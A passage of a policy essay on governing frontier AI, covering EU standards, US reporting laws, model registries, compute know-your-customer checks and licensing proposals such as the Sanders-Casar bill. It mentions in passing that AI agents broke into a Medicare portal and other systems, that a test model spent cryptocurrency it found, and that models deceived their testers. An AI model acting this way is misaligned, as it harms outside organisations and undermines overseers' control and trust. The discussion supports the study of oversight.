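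The delay then changed the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed not applying the rules for high-risk systems until the standards and other support were ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) then postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. A draft from the Council of the EU (2026) cited the late standards among the reasons. Nobody has shown that companies slowed the committee on purpose. But if legal duties can't start until a standard is ready, anyone who can slow the drafting can delay the law, which is a strong argument against making those duties depend on a committee's timetable.

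The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, more than three years after the original request. Like the rest of the Commission's request, the standard concerns high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement. So even if the committee had met every deadline, it would not have produced the tests for frontier models that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

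### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

For those models, the EU used a different process that was much closer to the white paper's proposal. Beginning in September 2024, the Commission's AI Office convened nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments to draft a code of practice. The independent experts who chaired the working groups included Yoshua Bengio and, as a vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, the white paper's first-named author. The experts published three drafts for comment and, after missing a deadline in May, the final text on 10 July 2025.

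The process took less than ten months, far less than JTC 21 needed for its first standard. One likely reason is that the chairs wrote the text and did not need the consensus of a whole committee. The drawback was that participants could comment on the text but not vote on it.

The AI Office invited the developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory called privileged treatment. Civil society groups protested when the third draft moved discrimination from the risks that companies must assess to a list they might consider. Copyright holders were dissatisfied with the final text as well. The workshops are documented, but it is unclear how much they changed the code, because the chairs also had legal and practical reasons for narrowing it. There was a fair case for holding them, since only the developers could say whether a proposed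 test was feasible, though the same case could be made for giving their critics equal time.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories, which matters more now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. Developers that don't sign still have to obey the Act, and its rules for AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

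The drafting has in a sense continued since then. The code requires companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted this requirement using the code's wording and purpose, EU law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and ended with a detailed checklist. Companies are likely to treat such a checklist as the working standard, although the thousand participants never negotiated it.

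### The American centre

The United States came closest to a public standard-setter for frontier AI in late 2023, when the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute was to develop tests and guidance. It had no power to compel anyone, but it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce described the centre as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing, and asked it to develop voluntary standards and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre continued to work on dangerous capabilities, and in 2026 it was still testing models, including the Chinese GLM-5.2, so the change affected its purpose more than its technical work. Maldonado proposed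 that the centre define frontier models in consultation with the private sector, but did not mention the ethics experts or consumer representatives whom Anderljung and colleagues wanted to include.

With no binding federal standard, state law has left companies to write most of their own safety standards. Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not specify which tests to run or what counts as passing. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules, but the developer decides how strict most of those rules are.

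## Registration and reporting to government

A government has to know who is training which models before it can apply any safety standard. Anderljung and colleagues wanted it to gather that information before trying stricter measures, because a regulator that doesn't understand an industry may pursue the wrong companies, choose ineffective remedies or cause unintended harm. California and New York, for example, set their compute thresholds without reliable figures for how much compute the leading models needed.

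In 2023 officials knew little beyond what developers chose to publish, and private groups did most of the independent monitoring. The white paper argued that governments could start to change this immediately, because better information would also help with existing systems, but that licensing should wait for evidence of large-scale danger.

### Four ways to find out

The least demanding way for a government to get this information is voluntary disclosure, in which it gives companies a common framework for describing their models and how they built them, but a company can leave out anything it wants to hide. A legislature can instead make reports compulsory, as American law has long done for the finances of listed companies. Since the regulator would still depend on each company's own account, the white paper also suggested audits, by officials or outsiders, against an established framework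 for managing risk. Finally, the law can protect employees who report dangers to the authorities, since they may already know where the problems are, while an auditor would have to guess where to look.

A government that collects developers' secrets becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. Anderljung and colleagues recommended strong information security, access for only a few officials, and rules on how long to keep the data. They also wanted regulators to ask only for what they clearly need. Collecting less information limits the damage from a breach, but it also leaves regulators with less information for understanding a model.

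### A registry of large models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) set out a detailed plan for a registry six days after the white paper. Hadfield had co-written the white paper, Cuéllar was a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. The plan covered generative models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The weights and data files would stay with the company.

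The most forceful part of the plan would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. Customers such as banks and hospitals would then have good reason to ask for proof of registration before buying, which would spare the government much of the policing. The rule would also reach further now than may have been expected in 2023, since many models have overtaken GPT-4. Airbnb, for instance, could probably use Alibaba's Qwen models only if Alibaba described its training methods to an American government office.

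The draft EU law of the time would have put details of foundation models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues preferred to keep registration confidential to protect trade secrets, and proposed no further duties for the time being. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues including Hadfield, later developed the idea and proposed that developers report a model before deploying it publicly. This would warn officials before a release, but it would be too late for a model that does damage during testing, as several did in 2026.

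### Checks on customers who buy computing power

A registry depends on developers coming forward. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023) proposed finding developers through the companies that rent out computing power. Cloud providers would have to verify who their customers are, as banks already do, before giving them access to very large amounts of compute. Providers would also keep records, watch for fraud and tell the Department of Commerce about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. The department could then tell providers to refuse those customers service.

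Providers could apply a compute threshold using their billing records. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take roughly 69 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. A provider would notice an order that large without looking at the customer's data.

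Egan and Heim were partly concerned with China, because American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on renting because it would push those customers towards other suppliers. They also pointed out that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They wanted to make sure every customer was a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent computers for itself. By 2026 an OpenAI model under test had paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, which made that possibility less far-fetched than it had seemed in 2023.

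The scheme has two gaps. A customer can split an order among several providers, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate and the government to explain how they could share information without breaking competition law. Companies with their own data centres don't need a provider, so the scheme would miss some of the richest developers unless it were extended to have these companies keep similar records, which Egan and Heim left as an open question.

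### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make reporting to the federal government compulsory. Companies developing a model above the order's threshold, or intending to, had to keep the government informed about their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Because companies had to report once they intended to train a model, officials would have heard about it much earlier than under the registry.

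The order also called for a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. This resembled Egan and Heim's scheme but left out domestic customers. The Department of Commerce proposed this rule and another requiring quarterly reports from developers, but had finalised neither when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

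Congress has not replaced it. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Trump administration has opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

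### What California and New York require

SB 53 did not create a registry. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Given what agents did inside OpenAI in 2026, these summaries may well be more useful than the incident reports. But the company writes the summary and can choose another reasonable schedule. New York imposes a similar duty, except that its office must agree to the schedule.

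From 1 January 2027, New York law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Developers must renew the statement at least every two years. It must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. It need not describe the models themselves, although the responsible office can ask for more information. New York will therefore start with a register of companies, which is much less than Hadfield and colleagues wanted.

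The table compares the reporting rules with the two proposals from July 2023. The New York figures come from the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Text | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | None specified for reporting serious accidents | Fines of no stated size, public naming, and loss of market access in the worst cases |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Registration before anyone deploys or uses the model | "Substantial penalties", at a minimum removal from the registry |
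| SB 53 | 15 days after discovering an incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

The states have set precise deadlines, which the 2023 texts did not, but their penalties are much weaker. A $3 million penalty equals about 40 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company that never registered in New York would owe $365,000 a year plus its share of the state office's costs. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents, but under both state laws, only larger companies can be fined for failing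 to report.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In both states, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

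OpenAI had documented its breach of the Medicare portal by 12 August 2026 and told the Australian agency 29 days later. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. But the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so neither law would have required a report, even if both had been in force, unless the deception category applied. A report would also have gone to a state office, which has no duty to tell the victim. Moran's bill covers security breaches and dangerous capabilities, which is closer to what the white paper's proposals needed, because regulators want to hear of dangers before they cause deaths.

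SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The special protection now covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. "Illusion" is too strong, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But those employees are less well protected if they report something dangerous but legal, which is likely to happen in a new field with few rules.

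### Whether someone can use the reports

Registration is often presented as the mild option because developers have to provide information but remain free to act. One objection is that it also achieves little, since a description of training methods is useless to an office where nobody can interpret it. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state attorney general created a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

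Hadfield and colleagues had answered this objection in advance by arguing that running a registry would build public expertise. That is plausible if the office can pay for experts, and New York has helped by charging its office's costs to the large developers. But the office has to compete with those developers for staff. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 whose writers included Cuéllar and Marta Ziosi, concluded that California needs better capacity for evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic.

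California and New York both exempt the reports from public records laws, so outsiders will not be able to make up for a weak office. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few large developers, the summaries will either contain little detail or make the developers easy to identify. Officials in different states can still help one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggested that they use an existing platform for financial regulators to share reports securely.

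### Developers who don't register

Another objection is that honest companies will register and dangerous people will not. Hadfield and colleagues accepted that most of those who complied would mean no harm, but replied that anyone who evaded a simple duty to register would be exposed to closer scrutiny. This works only if officials can discover the evasion. The two schemes of 2023 would therefore have worked best together, since officials could easily have spotted a customer who bought 69 million chip-hours but appeared on no register.

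Neither scheme would find a criminal who runs a downloaded open-weight model on a few rented chips, or a foreign laboratory with its own computers, so the objection is right about them. But registered companies are not necessarily safe, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in 2026 that their own models had broken into real systems.

### Licensing by degrees

Opponents of licensing have reason to suspect that registration will lead to it. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers see a need, and their own plan was a partial form of licensing. Officials could have taken a model off the market by removing it from the register, because nobody would have been allowed to use an unregistered model. But they could have removed a model only for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, so a developer that honestly described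 a dangerous model could have gone on selling it.

California's experience also supports the suspicion. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as a disclosure law. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to expand its safeguards (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the Governor published recommendations for state-set standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them.

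Governments can adopt stricter rules in good faith if the information collected justifies them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. But the California recommendations followed dozens of incidents that became public largely through the companies' own disclosures and the press, so they are weak evidence that the reporting system works. New York has a clearer legal limit on the move from reporting to stricter rules. The state's office can add reporting duties by regulation, but the RAISE Act does not let it refuse a properly completed statement or forbid a release.

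## Licensing the release and the training of models

New York's office can collect a developer's disclosure statement but cannot refuse the developer permission, as officials could under a licensing system. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as the most preventive way to make developers follow safety standards. Under licensing, a company has to show that it meets the standards before it acts, whereas a supervisory authority punishes a company after it has broken a rule.

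### Permission to release and permission to train

A deployment licence is permission to make a new frontier model widely available. Under the white paper's plan, a developer would get one by demonstrating that it met specified safety standards, and would keep it only while it continued to comply. A development licence is permission to train such a model. Because there is no model to test yet, the conditions mostly concern the company's conduct. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring adequate security against theft, a register of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

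Either kind of licence could apply to the company or to the activity. The white paper mentions this choice only in a footnote, but the two options differ a good deal in practice.

| | Licence for the company | Licence for each activity |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Officials approve a developer's security and management, and it may then train models within the rules | Officials approve each large training run |
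| Release | Officials approve a developer, which then judges for itself whether each model meets the standards | Officials approve each model, and perhaps each large update |

A company licence is less work for everyone, and it suits things that change little from one model to the next, such as the security of a data centre. But it works poorly against a single bad model from a generally careful company, and officials may hesitate to revoke it if hospitals and banks depend on that company's other products. Approving every model would solve this but slow releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, so a six-month review of GPT-6 Astra would still have been under way when its successor was ready.

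The white paper argued that a deployment licence would probably not be enough on its own. Before a model is released, thieves can steal it, and employees and paid testers may use it for months. Some developers may never release their model. They could use it to develop intellectual property, such as a new drug, and sell only that. They would then never need a deployment licence, however dangerous the model was. This gap is plausible, since the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal one.

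A development licence has the disadvantage of putting officials in charge of research. Anderljung and colleagues worried that regulation could hold back work on making models safer and more reliable, and that rules made too early could become tied to methods that soon go out of date. They wanted subsidies and other support to limit the cost for small organisations. They also said any licence should depend on both evidence of potential large-scale harm and a judgement that other approaches appear inadequate.

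They did not think the models of 2023 met the first condition. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra makes it much easier to argue that hacking now meets it. The other condition is harder to assess because governments have hardly tried the alternatives. California's reporting law is less than a year old, and the EU's rules for AI models became enforceable only in August 2026.

### Aircraft and pathogens

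Governments already require permission for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Most of these permissions are for selling or operating something. Permission to develop something is rarer, but the white paper gave two American examples. A company that wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and has to fly it under restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins have to register with the federal government, follow rules on handling them, undergo security assessments and allow inspections.

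The aircraft example shows that the law can treat research as dangerous in itself. Restricting where a prototype may fly is much like keeping an agent off the live internet during tests. OpenAI adopted that rule only after its agents had attacked another company. The comparison is weaker for the aftermath of an accident, because an agent, unlike an aircraft, could leave copies of itself behind.

Pathogens are the closer match because, like a model's weights, they are small, easy to copy and very hard to recover once they escape. However, the government regulates pathogens it already knows to be dangerous, while a developer applying to train a model cannot say with confidence what the model will be able to do. A development licence would therefore have to rely either on forecasts, which are still unreliable, or on requirements that make sense whatever the model can do. Security against theft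 is the clearest example of such a requirement and the easiest part of a development licence to justify.

### Why AI is a poor fit for drug-style approval

The comparison with drugs has been the most popular since Gary Marcus's Senate testimony, and scholars have examined it more closely than any other. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell tested it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They studied "approval regulation", in which a government licenses a product partly or wholly on the results of required experiments, and concluded that it would fit frontier AI badly if legislators copied it unchanged.

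One difficulty is defining the product. A pharmaceutical company tests a particular molecule, at set doses, for a stated illness, and patients then take the same molecule. But a model changes when its developer updates it, when a customer fine-tunes it and when somebody connects it to new tools. The regulator could not keep up if every change needed approval, but if no changes did, the model in use would soon differ from the one officials had approved. It is also not obvious who should apply for the licence when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third runs it for customers.

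Carpenter and Ezell also pointed to deep uncertainty about the harms. Economists distinguish risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from "Knightian" uncertainty, where they cannot. Drug trials deal mostly with risk. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If a model handled a billion requests and one in 100 million led to a disaster, there would be ten disasters. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 300 million trials without a disaster, and the testers would have to know which disasters to look for.

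Their other main objection is that the risks can spread. A drug's side effects mostly affect the person who takes it, although antibiotic resistance is an exception. A model can harm people who have never used it, and its weights can be copied and passed on. Testing a model is also riskier for outsiders than a drug trial, which endangers volunteers who have agreed to take part. In 2026, agents being tested attacked organisations that had not agreed to be involved.

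Deep uncertainty is the most serious of these objections. A regulator that cannot say what result would justify approval will either refuse too many models or approve them on weak evidence. The product problem looks manageable, because a law could require a new check only for large updates, as the white paper proposed. The spread of risks makes an approval less reliable, but it is also a reason to want one, since nobody can undo the harm later.

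Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. They emphasised that governments could learn from other forms of AI regulation and that better testing methods could remove some of the obstacles. American drug law itself developed in stages. The federal act of 1906 dealt largely with labelling and adulteration. From 1938 companies had to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling a drug after a fixed period if the FDA did not object. Congress did not require the agency's explicit approval and proof that a drug worked until 1962.

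The 1938 arrangement may suit AI better than the modern one. A developer would submit its risk assessment and could release the model after, say, 60 days unless officials objected. This would limit the delay and reduce the work for a small office, but an office with too few experts would let dangerous models through by default.

### The case that licensing cannot work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected licensing altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, described it as a form of "non-proliferation", an approach that its supporters likened to the control of nuclear weapons. Their argument has these steps:

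1. Malicious people will ignore a licence requirement and train models anyway.
2. The government would therefore have to look for unlicensed training, for example by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power.
3. The cost of training a model to any given level of capability keeps falling.
4. To keep up, the government would have to watch smaller and smaller users, with unprecedented cooperation from other countries.
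5. Restricting licences to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but it would buy a few years at most before too many people could afford such a model.
6. In the meantime only a handful of companies could build state-of-the-art models, and this concentration would make several risks worse.

The first step is true but proves less than it seems to, because licensing is mainly aimed at companies whose models criminals might use or steal, or whose models might do damage by themselves, rather than at criminals who train their own. The worst known incidents of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which would presumably have applied for licences.

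Narayanan and Kapoor gave two pieces of evidence for the third step. First, training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than more recent estimates for language models, so the premise is probably stronger than they knew. Second, they thought somebody could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million.

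The Falcon figure needs a closer look. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, which comes to

384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave Amazon's hourly price as between $1.44 and $4.10 per chip, so the run would have cost between about $0.8 million and $2.27 million. The cost is under $1 million only if the price is below about $1.81 an hour, near the bottom of that range. They noted that bulk buyers generally pay less, so their figure is plausible for a large customer, but someone paying typical list prices would have spent more. The estimate also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

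More importantly, Falcon was far smaller than the models that the main proposals would have licensed. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, the run used roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/400 of the white paper's example threshold of 10^26. So although Falcon shows that many people could afford a good model in 2023, it doesn't show that they could afford a frontier one.

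### How much time a licence could buy

The claim about "a few years" can be checked the same way. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in 2023. If the cost of matching that run falls sixfold a year, it will reach $1 million after about two and a half years. At the slower rate of the image classifiers, this would take about eight and a half years. Narayanan and Kapoor were about right if recent progress continues, and somewhat pessimistic otherwise.

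A licence in a single country may gain much less time. The leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, now trail the best closed ones by months, and an American licence would not bind Chinese developers. The estimate in years applies to an agreement that includes China, which is the unprecedented cooperation the fourth step refers to.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the newest capabilities still appear first in models that need vast resources. Few organisations can afford to train one, and none can do it secretly, so a licence for the leading models is enforceable for as long as they remain this expensive. The threshold for requiring a licence could also rise as the leading models advance. A regulator would then only have to make sure that someone had examined each new capability before it spread, rather than suppress old ones for ever.

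The reply is sound but incomplete, because the value of the delay depends on how people use it. A few years might be enough to improve vaccines and the screening of DNA orders, while a few months would mostly help with repairing software.

### Unenforceable and stifling at once

Critics sometimes argue both that anyone could evade a licence and that it would keep competitors out of the market. These complaints seem incompatible, because a licence that anyone can evade can hardly keep competitors out, and one that does keep them out is evidently working.

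Both complaints can be true because they concern different people. A start-up with investors and customers will obey the law, while a criminal group will not, and the group adds nothing to competition. A badly designed licence could therefore burden honest developers and miss dangerous ones. This can happen only if the licensing threshold covers models cheap enough for a criminal to train unnoticed.

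Suppose a licence costs a developer $5 million in testing and paperwork. For a model that costs $1 million to train, this multiplies the total cost by six, and a determined evader could hide the training run on a few hundred chips. For a model that costs $100 million, the licence adds 5%, and hiding 25,000 chips for nearly four months would be very difficult. The objections about cost and evasion are therefore strong against a low threshold and fairly weak against a high one. But a high threshold misses efficient models, as Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute showed, so legislators cannot solve the problem just by setting the threshold high.

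Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons to fear concentrating AI development among a few developers. Attackers can exploit a single flaw in thousands of applications if they all rely on one model. If many employers screen job applicants with the same model, someone rejected by one employer may be rejected by all of them. The few developers would also gain great influence over what people may say to chatbots and the opinions chatbots pass on.

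These are real dangers, but their example of an overused model, GPT-3.5, had reached that position without any licence. In 2023 it was hard to say how much concentration a licence would add. In 2026 a licence would probably add most to concentration by shutting Chinese open-weight models out of the American market, which would leave companies such as Airbnb with fewer and more expensive suppliers.

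### American constitutional limits

Even a well-designed licence would face challenges in American courts, the first on free speech grounds. Judges are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed such rules only if officials decide quickly, a court can promptly review the decision, and the censor has to justify a refusal.

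Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint on his source code, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code is speech but upheld a restriction on a program that unlocked DVDs, because the restriction targeted what the program did.

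It is harder to argue that model weights are speech than that source code is, because nobody reads a list of billions of numbers the way programmers read source code. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

On this reasoning, a licence to train a large model or run it as a service is easier to defend than a licence to publish weights, because training and running a model look more like conduct. This is awkward for supporters of licensing, since a check beforehand matters most for open release, which nobody can reverse. A rule aimed at dangerous functions, such as building complete cyberattacks, would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one covering every large model.

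An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A president therefore could not easily base a licensing regime on an existing statute. If Congress passes a new statute, it can leave details such as the threshold to officials, but it must give them some principle to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this requirement leniently, most recently in June 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

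Due process requires officials to give a company notice and a fair hearing before they take away its licence. It also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know what is forbidden, which is difficult with a term like "dangerous capability". These limits do not rule out licensing, but they are reasons for a statute to include precise definitions, deadlines for officials and quick access to a judge.

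### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Proposals in Congress have come closer to licensing since 2023. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. That minimum is about 1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing each day in the third quarter of 2026, so a rich company might pay it and carry on if officials could do nothing else.

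A much stricter bill followed on 23 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493), according to *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch petition supporting it. The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause work on less powerful "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that advanced systems are those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

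After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore license companies and also control the training and release of individual models. According to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), developers would also have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, and the department's secretary could adjust the threshold as the technology advanced.

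*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and ten-year bans on working in the industry. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar called the "corporate death penalty". They compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison to nuclear weapons fits chips, which are scarce and hard to make, better than model weights, which are easy to copy.

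With penalties this severe, the definitions matter a great deal, and they have changed. The sponsors' summary of early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the bill as Stan described it, a system must outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The later wording is narrower, but people could still disagree about whether a particular model meets it.

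Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call listed these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. It also reported that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for. Many current models might be illegal if deception alone were enough for a ban, since several have deceived their testers. The objection would be much weaker if deception were only a reason for closer monitoring.

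The bill also goes well beyond the white paper's two conditions, because the pause would stop all work above a compute threshold, including on models that turn out to be harmless. The sponsors think voluntary restraint has already failed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and says none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. That was too sweeping even then, because OpenAI had suspended some internal work on Astra in August without being legally required to.

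The pause has no fixed end, which may be its weakest feature. A Congress that refused to fund the department, or a president who left its posts empty, could prolong the pause indefinitely without a vote to extend it. To the extent that courts treat models as speech, *Freedman* also forbids an open-ended wait for permission. A pause of more than a few months could let Chinese developers overtake American ones unless China agreed to stop too. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged resistance to a domestic pause without such an agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek an agreement.

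Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted endorsements of the bill from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, but considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

The bill's prospects improved when Democrats won a majority in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day one", though Wilkins thought it unclear whether moderate Democrats would agree. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and it would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds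 majority in both chambers to override his veto.

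## A new agency or existing regulators, and with what powers

The Sanders-Casar bill would give a new federal department the power to approve AI models. Anderljung and colleagues thought it mattered a great deal whether a new or an existing agency supervised frontier AI, but they didn't say which they preferred. Altman asked for a new agency, and Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent oversight body in their framework. In the summer of 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham also introduced a bill to create a commission that would license the largest technology platforms.

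One argument for a new agency is that few people are good at drawing out a frontier model's hidden abilities, and an agency could put them in a single team instead of scattering them across the government. That team would also examine the whole model, whereas separate regulators for banking, medicines and transport might each examine it for their own purposes without anyone checking whether it could break into computer networks. A new agency could also be more independent than the Department of Commerce, which exists partly to help American business. Congress could give the agency's leaders fixed terms and no duty to promote the industry.

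Existing regulators know their sectors and already have legal powers they can use now. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that makes false claims about its software. A new agency would need a statute, then staff, then rules. But the white paper proposed that supervision begin before any hospital, bank or employer has used a model, and no existing regulator has obvious authority at that stage.

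### Rules that miss their target

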